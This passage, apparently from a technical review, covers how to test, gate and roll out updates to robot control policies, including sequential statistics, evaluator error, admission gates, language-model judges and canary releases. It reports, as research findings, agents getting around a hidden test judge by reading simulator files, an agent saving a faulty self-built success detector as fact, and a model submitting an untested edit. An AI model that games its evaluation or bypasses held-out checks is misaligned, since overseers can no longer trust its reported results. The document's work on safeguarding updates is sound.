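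The bound is so demanding because it allows for the possibility that every pair might differ. Ma and Wu's alternative counts wins and losses separately and applies an exact binomial limit to each. Each comparison now needs an upper and a lower limit for both wins and losses, which makes 12 limits in all, so each gets 0.0304/12 = 0.00253 of the error budget. If the candidate really lost 5% of the pairs, the chance of seeing no losses in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ. Requiring that chance to be no more than 0.00253 gives

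n ≥ ln(0.00253)/ln(0.95) ≈ 116.6

If no outcomes differ within pairs, 117 pairs per comparison are enough, or 702 attempts in total. A single loss among the 117 raises the possible fall to 6.8 points, and allowing for that loss would have required 161 pairs. Testing only 117 pairs therefore suits an update that barely affects the old skill. A retrained network that changes every movement slightly may produce many pairs with different outcomes, which would require more trials. Showing a gain on the new skill can also take more trials.

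The shrinking budget lengthens the tests only slowly, because the number of pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the attempt number. The same check needs 250 pairs at the 30th attempt and 347 at the 365th. After a year of nightly candidates, a test would be roughly three times as long as the first.

Ma and Wu's guarantee holds only if the pairs of trials are independent draws from a fixed set of conditions, and the policies and scoring stay unchanged. The team must also set the number of pairs in advance and collect new pairs for every attempt. The guarantee covers only success rates on the tested tasks.

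### Looking at results as they arrive

Most people testing a robot check the score before the last trial, and if the result falls just short, they're tempted to run another 20. With an ordinary test, each extra look makes it more likely that a useless candidate will pass by luck. Yu simulated a team that applied a standard paired test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and stopped as soon as the candidate passed. Useless candidates passed 16.1% of the time, although the test's nominal error rate was 5%.

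Sequential tests account for these looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes STEP, a test in which the evaluator chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials beforehand. STEP divides the error rate among the possible stopping points. With a 5% rate and at most 50 trials of each policy, each point gets 0.1%. The software then calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point.

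One version of a policy for folding a towel with a two-armed robot succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and a later version succeeded in 92%. STEP and two other sequential tests needed only 17 to 23 trials of each version to detect the difference. Two other policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, the same 8-point gap as in the mug example. After 100 physical trials of each, none of the tests gave a conclusive result.

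N-SCORE, a later method from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also handles partial scores. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the candidate before each pair of trials:

new stake = stake × [1 + ξ × (candidate's score − incumbent's score)]

Scores and ξ both lie between 0 and 1, and ξ sets the size of the bet. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every pair and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly judging the candidate better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins without a loss bring the stake to 25.6. After 21 wins and 13 losses, the stake is about 0.6 if it has not already reached 20. N-SCORE adjusts ξ using earlier pairs.

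Partial scores can save many trials. In a physical test of cutting an apple, neither STEP nor N-SCORE could separate two policies by success or failure within 50 trials each. When each completed subtask earned credit, N-SCORE needed 29. Over five physical tasks, partial scores and early stopping cut the total from 500 trials to 286. But partial scores measure something slightly different from success, since a policy can complete more subtasks without finishing more jobs. Anyone who cares about finished jobs should store both the partial score and whether the robot succeeded.

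Small gains take many episodes to detect, even with sequential tests. In Yu's simulations with a true gain of 8 points, one such test used 700 episodes on average and detected the gain in 86% of runs. Another used 920 on average and detected it in 61%.

### When the evaluator is wrong

All these calculations assume that the recorded successes and failures are correct. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents improve robots by writing control programs and saving useful skills and notes. In one simulated experiment, the agents had no outside judge and had to build their own success detectors. An agent using Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether objects had been placed correctly and calibrated it on 16 episodes. Only three of these were failures, and in all three the object had not moved.

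The program later reported success on 699 attempts and was wrong on 91% of them. Because a reported success also stopped the robot, 637 attempts ended without another try at the grasp. The agent saved the program's result in memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run's success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up but without this program.

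A confidence interval calculated from those 699 verdicts would have been narrow and badly wrong, so the evaluator needs its own error estimate. Even if the program had rejected all three failures during calibration, and those failures had been typical, it could still have been passing up to 63% of failures, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that an evaluator passes fewer than 5% of failures, a team has to see it reject 59 in a row. Those failures should include near misses and slow slips as well as objects that never moved.

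An evaluator that makes the same mistakes with both policies hides part of a real gain. Let s be the share of true successes it recognises and c the share of true failures. If a policy's true success rate is p, the evaluator reports

s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

The measured difference between two policies is therefore the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1. The best detector in FailBench has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, so its factor is 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54. With this detector, a real gain of 8 points would be measured as about 4.3.

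Training can also push a candidate towards behaviour that the evaluator wrongly counts as success. Suppose a detector recognises every good grasp but also passes 5% of the incumbent's failures and 40% of the candidate's, because the candidate has learned to let objects slip so slowly that they appear to be held. An incumbent with a true success rate of 74% would score 75.3%, while a candidate with a true rate of 70% would score 82%. More trials would only narrow the interval around this false gain, so the evaluator's error rates have to be measured on attempts by the new candidate as well as on old recordings.

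### Picking winners and reusing tests

An overnight run may produce many versions, and the team naturally tests the one that scored best. Its score is probably too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to come from a version that was lucky as well as good. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, gives the general statement, in which Δ̂ is the measured gain of each candidate, E the average over repeated experiments and max the largest value among the candidates:

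E[max Δ̂] ≥ max E[Δ̂]

In a simulated project to improve a robot policy on ten household tasks, Yu found that the best of many scores can be much too high. One version scored 63% in 100 episodes and became the champion, but its success rate over 1,200 episodes was 56.5%. Yu calculates that the best of 27 such scores overstates performance by 9.8 points on average. The mug candidate's 8-point lead could easily be luck if it was the best of 27 equally good versions.

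The simplest remedy is to choose an update using one set of trials and judge it on another. *BRIDGE* tests a version of this on prediction models, many of them for medicine. It divides the available data into three parts, chooses an update using two, judges it on the third, and rotates the parts. Without this separation, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that showed any gain were no better on new data, and the share rose to between 38% and 64% among updates that gained half a point or less. These percentages come from models with hundreds or thousands of test cases, and chance produces much larger gains when a robot has only 40 trials.

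Reusing the same test causes another problem. If an agent sees which test cases failed and writes its next candidate to fix them, the candidate depends on the test set, even if nobody trains on it. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, limits this dependence by revealing only whether a candidate passed. The agent can still adapt to that result, so REUSE divides the error budget over every possible sequence of past decisions.

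The number of possible adoption histories grows quickly. In round 10, after two earlier adoptions and with eight candidates in each round, there are 36 ways to place the adoptions among the nine earlier rounds and 8² ways to choose the adopted candidates, which makes 2,304 histories. Each history has eight new candidates to test. After further weighting by round and number of adoptions, each comparison gets about two billionths of the total probability, so a candidate would need about 30 wins without a loss to pass.

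In experiments on a program that classifies forest cover, a language model proposed changes for 200 rounds. Under the less careful rules, up to 20.7% of adopted changes brought no real improvement. REUSE adopted no such changes in 30 runs at either test-set size. A simpler rule that split the error budget evenly also avoided them, so the experiments don't show that counting histories was necessary. The main practical difference was that accuracy rose more under REUSE, by 7.02 points with 2,000 test examples, compared with 2.35 under the even split.

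Few robot teams have 2,000 test cases. A team can run new physical trials for each candidate, but if it always uses the same 12 mugs in the same marked positions, it is still reusing a benchmark. It helps to keep some mugs and positions hidden from both the developers and the improving agent. Wang and colleagues did this in simulation with a separate judge that held the final test states. Some agents got around the separation, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

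### Simulators that flatter a policy

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the results can differ from those on a real robot. Ma and Wu show how large the difference can be with a deliberately simple model of pushing. An action of size a moves an object by a − 0.35a², so the object moves less per unit of push as a grows. The simulator fits a straight line to 32 small pushes, between 0.05 and 0.3, and is then used to predict the effect of much larger ones.

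The fitted line predicts that a push will move the object 0.65 units, but the push actually moves it about 0.53. The attempt fails because the error can be no more than 0.06. A search program tried 256 actions and kept the one that scored best in the simulator. On separate simulated trials, that action's success rate was 40.8 percentage points higher than its true rate. The gap was 41.9 points when the program used new simulated trials for each action. When the true physics had no curve, the gaps were 0.15 and 0.32 points, respectively.

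The test is synthetic and has no robot, but it separates two errors. New simulated trials can show that a winning score was lucky, but they can't correct a simulator that is wrong about large pushes, because every new trial contains the same mistake. Ma and Wu therefore use simulated scores to rank candidates but never count them as independent evidence about the real environment. For the mug arm, even a few paired physical trials would provide evidence that simulated grasps can't, however many are run. Methods exist for combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones, but according to *Beyond Binary Success* they don't yet cover comparisons between policies.

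### Conditions that differ from the test

An interval applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. In SEAR's simulations, programs written by Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 94.4% of trials when only the starting positions were new. On the same tasks, the rate fell to 66.0% with hidden hardware faults, such as worn gripper pads, and to 47.7% with changed scenes. When the fault was a moved camera, the programs succeeded 9% of the time, because they calculated object positions from the old camera location. More trials with the original camera position would have made the 94.4% estimate more precise without revealing this weakness.

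A robot that resets its own scene can also choose easy conditions without anyone noticing. In SEAR's physical tests, practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. If those ten trials had been a fixed, representative sample, a perfect score would imply a success rate of at least 74%, at 95% confidence. Six practice runs reached ten in a row. An operator then tested each resulting policy on ten new scenes. One policy succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on only four each.

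Stopping at the first streak favours lucky runs, but Wang and colleagues trace the failures mainly to the resets. In a task where the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. Someone other than the improving agent should therefore choose the test conditions and record how often each kind of start occurred.

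### Updates to the training procedure

Trials of one policy can't show how good a new training procedure is. The procedure might produce a strong policy on one run and a weak one on the next, and a thousand grasps with the first policy wouldn't reveal this. In SEAR, two runs with the same model and set-up ended 20.9 points apart. A team comparing procedures has to repeat the training, and the number of runs limits how confident it can be. Wang and colleagues used three runs for most comparisons and still say their ranking of the language models is not firm.

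The old procedure should also get the same amount of practice. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, two of five language models did slightly better in the best of three short attempts than in one long session of the same total length. A team that compared the long session with only one short attempt might have credited learning for a gain that came from trying more often.

### What to store beside an update

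According to its provenance record, grasp-14 held the mug in 31 of 40 trials and grasp-13 held it in 24. That is a gain of 17.5 percentage points, with an Agresti–Caffo margin of error of 19.7 points. The entry below adds what a later engineer would need to interpret the result. As before, the values are invented.

| Item | Entry for grasp-14 |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 17.5 points better than grasp-13; 31 of 40 against 24 of 40 |
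| Interval | −3.0 to +36.3 points, Agresti–Caffo, 95%; 40 trials each, fixed in advance |
| Posterior | About 95% that grasp-14 is better, with all success rates equally likely beforehand |
| Selection | Best of 3 versions on separate practice trials; no earlier use of these 40 trials |
| Tested conditions | Arm 3; 8 dry mugs; kitchen table; daylight; pads fitted 28 September; camera calibration of 5 October; force limit 15 newtons |
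| Not tested | Wet mugs, the glass shelf, other arms |
| Evaluator error | A second person judged 20 trials from video and disagreed on 1; the true rate could be as high as 22% |
| Stale after | Retraining; a new camera calibration, gripper pads or force limit; a changed judging rule; new kinds of mug; 5,000 grasps |

Selection has its own row because a score used to choose a version is a biased estimate of that version's performance. In Yu's project, the records at first presented the champion's lucky 63% as an unbiased estimate. If the evaluator is a program, its entry should give the share of failures it passes and the share of successes it rejects. The share of declared successes that are wrong, such as SEAR's 91%, also depends on how often the robot succeeds, so it will change as the policy changes.

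Software can automatically mark some estimates as stale. AgenticRobotics ties each score to the exact version of the policy tested. If someone retrains the policy, the system marks the new version as unvalidated and shows the old score only as history. Yu tested this rule in software, but it has not yet been used in a real project.

Such a check can't detect a change that leaves the files untouched. During SEAR's physical practice, a robot wore through its gripper pads, which could happen without any change to its software. The record therefore needs measurable expiry conditions, such as a number of grasps, a date for the next calibration check, or a limit on how far the camera may move.

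## Deciding whether to adopt an update

When the shift engineer came in on 6 October, grasp-14 looked better than grasp-13, but the interval for its gain included zero. A person or a rule had to decide whether to adopt it. An admission gate is a rule that accepts, rejects or defers a candidate on stated evidence. It is useful mainly because the team sets its terms before seeing the results.

### The gate, step by step

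In Ma and Wu's proposed procedure, the team may use any evidence, including old test scores and simulators, to produce candidates and choose one. It then commits to a test by writing down the exact candidate, the versions to compare it with, the skills to check, the number of trials for each, and this attempt's share of the error budget. If the team lacks the resources for one of the required checks, it defers the candidate immediately. Otherwise the robot runs fresh paired trials, and software calculates an interval for each comparison.

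Two limits turn the intervals into a decision: the smallest gain worth having on the new task, and the largest tolerable loss on each old one. Ma and Wu set both at 5 points. The gate accepts a candidate if every interval lies wholly on the right side of its limit, rejects it if any interval lies wholly on the wrong side, and defers it in all other cases. For an arm that grasps mugs and already stacks plates, the results might look like this (the values are invented, apart from grasp-14's interval for mugs):

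| Change on mugs | Change on plates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +6 to +21 points | −4 to +3 points | Accept |
| +6 to +21 points | −14 to −7 points | Reject: plate stacking has fallen by more than 5 points |
| −3 to +36 points | −4 to +3 points | Defer: the gain on mugs may be less than 5 points |

The incumbent stays in service after a rejection or a deferral. A rejected candidate needs a diagnosis, while a deferred one may be good but need more trials. A second attempt needs new trials and its own, smaller share of the error budget.

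### Separate limits for gain and loss

If a candidate is 20 points better at mugs and 10 points worse at plates, the average gain of 5 points hides the loss on plates. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore sets separate requirements. The candidate must improve on the incumbent by a preset amount on at least one main objective, and no protected skill may fall more than a preset amount below a stored reference version. The candidate must also pass mandatory checks, such as tool permissions and resource ceilings, however high it scores. Lonkar has tested the framework only in a statistical simulation, with no working agent.

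The reference version matters because small losses add up. If a team compares each candidate only with the incumbent and tolerates a loss of 5 points, ten updates that each lose 4 points on plate stacking can all pass, leaving the robot 40 points worse at it. Comparing every candidate with one fixed early version prevents this but can miss later forgetting. In an example that Ma and Wu constructed, success on a task goes from 30% to 90% and then to 26%. The last version passes because it is only 4 points below the original, although the robot has lost everything it had learned since.

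To address this, Ma and Wu move the reference forward. After accepting an update, the team makes it the new reference for an old skill if the lower end of that skill's interval is at least zero, meaning that the trials show no loss. If the trials had shown the rise to 90%, that version would have become the reference, and the drop to 26% would have failed by a wide margin. This step needs no extra trials because the team already has the interval, but it does not protect gains too small for the trials to confirm. In Ma and Wu's simulation, most tasks reached near-perfect success immediately, so Ma and Wu could not measure how much moving the reference helps. When a team replaces a reference for some other reason, Lonkar requires a "bridge test" between the old and new references, and calculates how much loss could build up over a series of replacements.

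Each protected skill increases the number of trials needed. By Ma and Wu's formula, a gate with ten comparisons needs at least 222 pairs of episodes per comparison by the eighth attempt, or 4,440 episodes in total, even if no outcome differs between the two policies. Limiting what an update can change requires less testing. Ma and Wu note that a proof that an update cannot change old behaviour would make these trials unnecessary. Adding a new program to a skill library comes close to that guarantee, provided that the planner cannot choose the program for old tasks.

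### A gate that blocked learning

Ma and Wu tested their gate in a very simple simulation, in which a robot pushes an object once and succeeds if it stops close enough to a target. There are ten kinds of object, and some slide more easily than others. The robot starts with two kinds and meets the other eight one at a time. Across 32 random seeds, this gave 256 occasions for an update. On each occasion the robot had four candidate updates. Two were trained only on demonstrations with the new object. One used replay, which mixes stored demonstrations of old tasks into the training. The last changed only the setting for the new object.

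Ma and Wu first compared the gates alone by giving each one the same stream of updates, regardless of which ones it admitted. With 2,000 test episodes per stage, the gate that counts paired wins and losses admitted 81 of the 256 updates (31.6%), while the gate based on Hoeffding's inequality admitted none. With 20,000 episodes, the paired gate admitted 229 and the Hoeffding gate still admitted none. With 200 episodes, neither gate admitted any. None of the admitted updates broke the limits.

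The paired gate mostly had too few trials. Its 2,000 episodes had to be split between two policies and across every comparison. The third update had five comparisons with 200 pairs each, more than the 170 that Ma and Wu's formula required to clear an unchanged old skill. The fourth update had six comparisons with 166 pairs each, but the required number had risen to 185. From then on, the gate had to defer every candidate, however good it was.

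Ma and Wu then let each rule's decisions shape what the robot learned next, again with 2,000 test episodes per stage:

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success, all ten objects | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Always adopt, trained on the new object only | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Always adopt, trained with replay | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
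| Adopt if a learned physics model predicts success | 87.1% | 10.0% | 98.4% | 0.5 points |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

An opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate meets every limit, and the robot misses it if it adopts none of the candidates that do. Ma and Wu count rounds rather than candidates because if four candidates met every limit and the robot adopted one, counting candidates would give a miss rate of 75% even though the robot had not missed the opportunity.

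This experiment may show that a gate can stop a robot from learning. The Hoeffding gate never admitted a harmful update, so it would get a perfect score on a measure of harmful adoptions alone, but the robot learned nothing. The paired gate also caused no forgetting, but the robot finished 40 points behind one with no gate.

The other interpretation is that this simulator is unusually favourable to replay. The robot always knew which kind of object it had, each kind had its own adjustable setting, and the memory was large enough for every demonstration. Under these conditions replay never damaged an old skill, so a gate had no harm to prevent. Replay may protect old skills less well in a large neural network, which uses the same weights for many tasks. But the simulator also favoured the paired gate, because one candidate did not change old behaviour at all, and that case needs the fewest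 trials.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a team should check whether any candidate could pass within its test budget, but it provides little evidence about whether replay could replace a gate on a real robot. The two methods also serve different purposes, so a team can train with replay and still use a gate to test the result.

### Cases where a gate helped

Results from richer simulations are more favourable. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent use screenshots and a few tools to operate a simulated arm on manipulation tasks from the robosuite and LIBERO collections. After each round, a second agent read the full record of every attempt and proposed one change to the harness. Under a champion–challenger rule, both versions were tested on the same 100 cases, and the revised harness replaced the current one only if it succeeded in more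 of them.

When the system accepted every revision instead, success on those cases fell from 42% to 34% within ten rounds, because a revision that had succeeded once by luck became the basis for all later ones. With the champion–challenger rule, 8 of 30 revisions passed, and success in 100 attempts at different, held-out tasks rose from 51% to 67%. The Agresti–Caffo interval for the gain is about 2 to 29 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

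The number of cases mattered as much as the rule. With ten cases, success on them rose from 30% to 70%, but held-out success reached only 54%. With five cases, a single changed outcome moved the score by 20 points, and the final harness succeeded on 47% of held-out tasks, slightly fewer than the original. Wei and colleagues ran one campaign at each size, so the figures could change on a repeat. Their rule also has no separate limit on how many cases a challenger can break, so one that fixes six and breaks five will pass.

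Reusing the same cases for many rounds could inflate the winner's score. In *DynaHarness* (2026), which describes a similar simulated system, the gain held up on new starting states: the final champion beat an earlier version by 14.25 points during development and by 14.375 points from the new states. Its performance still depended on the conditions under which it was selected, which came from LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO with altered tasks. On standard LIBERO, it succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, while a build adapted to those tasks reached 97.05%. More than half of the champion's 2,000 attempts there failed because they reached a step limit.

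Zhang and colleagues designed Robo-COP to test a candidate policy during normal jobs before adopting it. Because the old policy or a scripted motion can finish a job that the candidate fails, a language model reviews what the candidate achieved each time it was called. Robo-COP adopts the candidate only if the target skills have improved and neither overall success nor any skill gained from an earlier update has dropped by more than a set margin. It can reject a clear failure early but never adopts a candidate before the trial period ends. If the candidate was called too few times to judge, Robo-COP discards it.

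In simulation, Robo-COP's held-out average was 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for a version that retrained every 30 jobs and put each new policy into service without checking it. Retraining without checks gained only one point over never retraining. The 8-point difference can't be credited to the gate alone, because Robo-COP also chooses when to train. Each method had one learning run per task.

Robo-COP's rule is looser than Ma and Wu's in one respect. It checks an earlier skill only if the candidate used that skill often enough during the trial period, so a skill that wasn't needed then goes unchecked. Ma and Wu's rule would defer the candidate in that case for lack of evidence.

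Other systems use similar gates, but it is harder to tell from their results what the gate contributed. In *RoboBridge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a revised skill replaces the current one only if it is valid and works better under comparable conditions, both in simulation and on a real robot. *RoboRSI* (2026) describes a system that releases only validated revisions to its next round. In a one-day simulated run, the number of tasks it had solved at least once rose from 32 to 71 out of 120. That count can never go down, so it would not show whether the system had lost a skill.

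### False promotions and better policies

AgenticRobotics, the software that Yu describes, uses a rule that requires little calculation. The software promotes a candidate outright if the measured gain is at least 1.5 times the Agresti–Caffo margin. A smaller gain leads to a second test with paired episodes. In the earlier example with a margin of 11.4 points, outright promotion would require a gain of at least 17.1 points, so the 8-point gain would lead to the paired test. After a round with no gain, the software has to try a different kind of change.

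An operator can replace the calculated margin with a fixed one based on past measurements. Yu raised the requirement to a fixed 12 points after a simulated project promoted a policy on an 8-point gain that was probably luck. To measure the effect, Yu evaluated eight saved versions of another policy in 1,600 simulated episodes and replayed the choice among them many times. The 12-point rule produced 0.001 false promotions per run, compared with 0.005 for the 8-point rule.

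However, the 12-point rule ended with policies that succeeded in 50.0% of held-out episodes, while taking the last version gave 60.0% and required no testing. Every method that chose by measured score did worse than taking the last version, partly because different versions did best on the tasks used for choosing and on the held-out tasks. Yu warns that this policy improved steadily throughout training, which is the easiest case for always taking the latest version. If training had gone wrong near the end, the result would probably have been reversed.

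A gate can only accept or reject the updates proposed to it. In *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, Alzahrani (2026) changed the model that proposed updates to a simulated team of investment agents and kept the gate fixed. False promotions stayed between 3.2% and 3.5% per update, but performance rose and fell with the quality of the proposals. This was a financial simulation, but together with Yu's result it suggests that a robot team should judge a gate by the mistakes it prevents and the good updates it lets through, and rely on the training procedure for better candidates.

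### Keeping the rule out of the updater's reach

Software that can edit its own acceptance rule can easily make every candidate pass. Alzahrani keeps this rule in code that the language model cannot change. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a four-legged robot that inspects a warehouse. Between missions, the software may use records of past work to revise the robot's task templates, choice of skills and recovery rules. Each revision must pass a fixed set of regression tests and receive authorisation before release, and it takes effect only between missions.

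In RegenHarness, the updater is not allowed to weaken the "commit gate", the check that decides whether a step of a job is finished. Otherwise, an update might raise the robot's measured success rate without changing what the robot does. The gate does not receive the planning model's own claim of success, and it never counts missing evidence as success. In one physical demonstration, the robot had to walk a circuit, so its final position near the endpoint could not prove that it had completed the route. The demonstrations document individual missions and do not measure how often the gate stops a bad update.

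### Who may judge

The household agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* tests its own changes. At night, between periods of work, it looks for faults in its record and edits its own weights. It found that it wasted about a third of its practice steps because its reasoning reached the length limit before it chose an action. On the second of four nights, it ran 13 paired tests of possible edits and then asked for a single confirmation on 256 reserved tasks. It kept the edit, and success on separate held-out tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

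On two nights the agent found no edit worth confirming. On the fourth night, an edit improved results in the agent's own tests but not on the reserved tasks, and the agent withdrew it. The agent makes the final decision but does not control the test. The environment determines whether a task is complete, the agent cannot practise on the reserved tasks, and the software labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. A smaller model under the same protocol submitted an edit it had never tested, which failed the confirmation.

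The acceptance rule still has a gap because it lets the agent keep an edit if the fault has clearly decreased and completed tasks have "not clearly fallen". On the held-out tasks, outcomes differed in about 27% of pairs. At that rate, two standard errors over 256 pairs is roughly 6.5 percentage points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily count as noise. Ma and Wu's rule would require evidence that the loss was smaller than a stated limit.

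Many robots get no reliable signal of success from their environment, so a language model judges instead. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, found that such a judge can stop working without anyone noticing. On their platform for improving software agents, a language model scored each proposed training set for variety and was supposed to give a low score if most examples came from one task. In one test of the deployed version, the judge returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied 33% or 83% of the examples. Across all the tests, 9 of 37 configurations gave the same score at every level of imbalance, and none reported an error. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, which was the one in service. That model also ran 33 of the 37 configurations, but the two larger models did respond to imbalance on identical inputs.

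Wang and Qi measure a judge's strength by comparing its verdicts with those of a trusted reference:

σ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of successes and failures that the judge identifies correctly. FP is the number of failures it passes, and FN is the number of successes it rejects. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict, even if most of its verdicts are correct. In a test on 80 attempts by an airline booking agent, a language model judged 30 successes and 38 failures correctly, passed 4 failures and rejected 8 successes. That gives a score of (30 × 38 − 4 × 8)/1,580, or 0.70.

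The single strength score does not show which mistakes a judge makes. Another check in the same test had a strength of 0.67 but passed 21% of failures, compared with 10% for the language model. Passing failures lets bad updates through, so Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on the share of failures a judge passes. They also count tasks instead of attempts, because all four of the language model's wrong approvals came from repeated attempts at one task. Counting by task, its true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 37%.

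Two quick tests can expose a judge that isn't assessing what it should. The first is to remove the thing being assessed and see whether the score changes, which took Wang and Qi 40 calls. For the mug arm, an engineer could cut the lift from each video and check whether the judge still reports a secure hold. The second is to check that the settings the judge relies on take effect. Three of Wang and Qi's settings had no effect, including one that was supposed to force a fixed output format. A clearer instruction also helped. When the prompt gave a numerical limit for imbalance, the judge applied it in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording.

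### When human sign-off is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if the harm it prevents would cost more than the reviewer's time. Suppose, with invented values, that 5% of the updates that pass a gate are harmful, a reviewer would catch half of them, and each review costs $40. Review is then worthwhile if harmful updates cost more than $40/(0.05 × 0.5) = $1,600 on average. This is why a kitchen arm that might chip a mug needs less review than one that works next to people.

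To have a good chance of catching a fault, the reviewer needs videos of the failed trials, test results for the robot's old skills, and a list of untested conditions.

Wang and Qi let a change go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and measured the judge's strength as high enough. If either the old version or the measurement is missing, the platform makes no decision and records why, so that a person can see which changes are waiting. Edits to prompts, tools and skills can run unattended on their platform, but changes to weights need a person's approval because a learned judge evaluates them. Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits, and their data did not establish how strong a judge must be. Weaker judges picked worse changes, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

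A robot needs a stricter version of this rule, because restoring a saved copy of the software doesn't repair anything the robot has broken. A person should decide whether to adopt any update that raises force or speed, or brings the arm closer to people, even if the judge is good. The same applies to any change to an evaluator, an acceptance limit or the training procedure, since a mistake there affects every later update. Lonkar reserves human review for changes with large or unclear consequences, and leaves definite requirements such as permissions and resource ceilings to automatic checks. A new camera offset that passes a measured alignment test rarely needs human review.

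Deferred candidates are also worth a reviewer's time. Ma and Wu's limits would have deferred grasp-14, and Yu's rule would have sent it for a paired test, since its gain of 17.5 points is well short of the 29.5 needed for outright promotion. The shift engineer adopted it on arm 3 only. That is defensible, because grasp-14 is probably better, a person judged its trials, and a mistake would affect one arm. But even with no breakages in 40 trials, grasp-14 could break as many as one mug in 14, at 95% confidence. The record should therefore show that the engineer overrode a deferral, and why, so that nobody later mistakes the decision for a pass and installs grasp-14 on the other arms.

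## Noticing a harmful update and finding which one it was

When the shift engineer adopted grasp-14, the evidence left some chance that it was worse than grasp-13. The team now has to notice quickly if the arm drops or breaks more mugs, and then work out whether grasp-14 is the cause.

### Releasing a version in stages

A team can limit the damage from a bad update by giving the new version control gradually. In shadow running, the new version receives the same camera images and joint readings as the old one and computes its own commands, but only the old version moves the arm. Comparing the two sets of commands shows whether the new version crashes, responds too late or commands too much force, without putting a mug at risk. The comparison can't show whether the new version would have held the mug, because each new image shows the result of the old version's last movement. Once the two versions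 disagree, the new one is responding to a situation that its own commands would not have produced.

A canary release gives the candidate real control over a small part of the work for a set period, called the soak window. On a website, that part is a fraction of user requests. For robots, it could be one arm out of ten, or every tenth job on each arm. Arm 3 is in effect a canary for grasp-14, but it makes grasp-14 look better than it would on the other arms, which have older gripper pads. Giving grasp-14 every tenth job on all the arms would test it on worn pads too and let the team compare both versions on the same hardware on the same day.

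The plan for a fleet of ten arms might look like this. The limits are made up for this example, and the team should write down its own before each stage begins.

| Stage | What moves the arms | What the team can learn | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | grasp-13 | Whether grasp-14 crashes, responds late or exceeds limits | Any request above 15 newtons |
| Canary | grasp-14 on one arm | How often it drops mugs in daily work | One broken mug, or three fallback takeovers in a day |
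| Wider release | grasp-14 on five arms | Whether results depend on pads, cameras or rooms | The same limits on any arm |
| Full release | grasp-14 on all ten | Rare faults | The same limits, or a clear fall in success |

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers et al., 2026) describes a release pipeline of this kind for robots whose planner is a language model. It mainly addresses certification. A robot's certificate may refer to a hash of its software, and with ordinary canary tools that hash changes as soon as the new version starts, so a regulated robot might need a new certificate for every canary. ICAN-DEPLOY calculates the hash from the names of the robot's skills, its prompt, its policy files and a few other fixed items, and leaves out the skills' version numbers. It keeps those in two tables, one for the versions in service and one for the version on trial. Promotion copies the trial entry into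 the in-service table in a single step, and a rollback deletes the trial entry.

The tests used a Franka Panda arm in the MuJoCo simulator. Over 100 canary cycles the hash never changed, while a variant that included version numbers produced three different hashes in every cycle. In 50 more runs, the experimenters made the monitoring code crash partway through the canary. ICAN-DEPLOY returned to the old version every time. When its error handler was removed, the new version stayed active in all 50 runs.

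None of this ran on a physical robot, and the experiments did not measure whether a canary detects harm. The validity check and the shadow stage together took an average of 1.7 milliseconds, which is long enough to update some records but not to replay any of the robot's work. Each soak window lasted 30 seconds and included five grasp requests. A constant hash also doesn't imply constant behaviour. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a new grasp skill with a more aggressive torque profile would leave the robot's identity unchanged, so the provenance record still has to name the exact version.

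### A fallback controller at every stage

A canary arm can still hurt someone on its first job, so a fallback controller should be ready whenever the candidate has control. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor selects which controller is active. Engineers first used this arrangement to try out new controllers and update control software on running systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the main controller may be an unverified neural network, while the safe one may do no more than stop the robot or keep it balanced.

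The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the system back. Suppose the mug arm moves towards a person at 0.5 metres per second, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and needs 0.05 seconds to react. It travels 2.5 centimetres while reacting and 0.5²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres, while braking, so the monitor has to switch at least 7.5 centimetres before the limit. If an update doubles the speed, this distance grows to 25 centimetres. A fixed 10-centimetre margin would be enough for the old policy but not the new one, so the switching rule should use speed as well as position.

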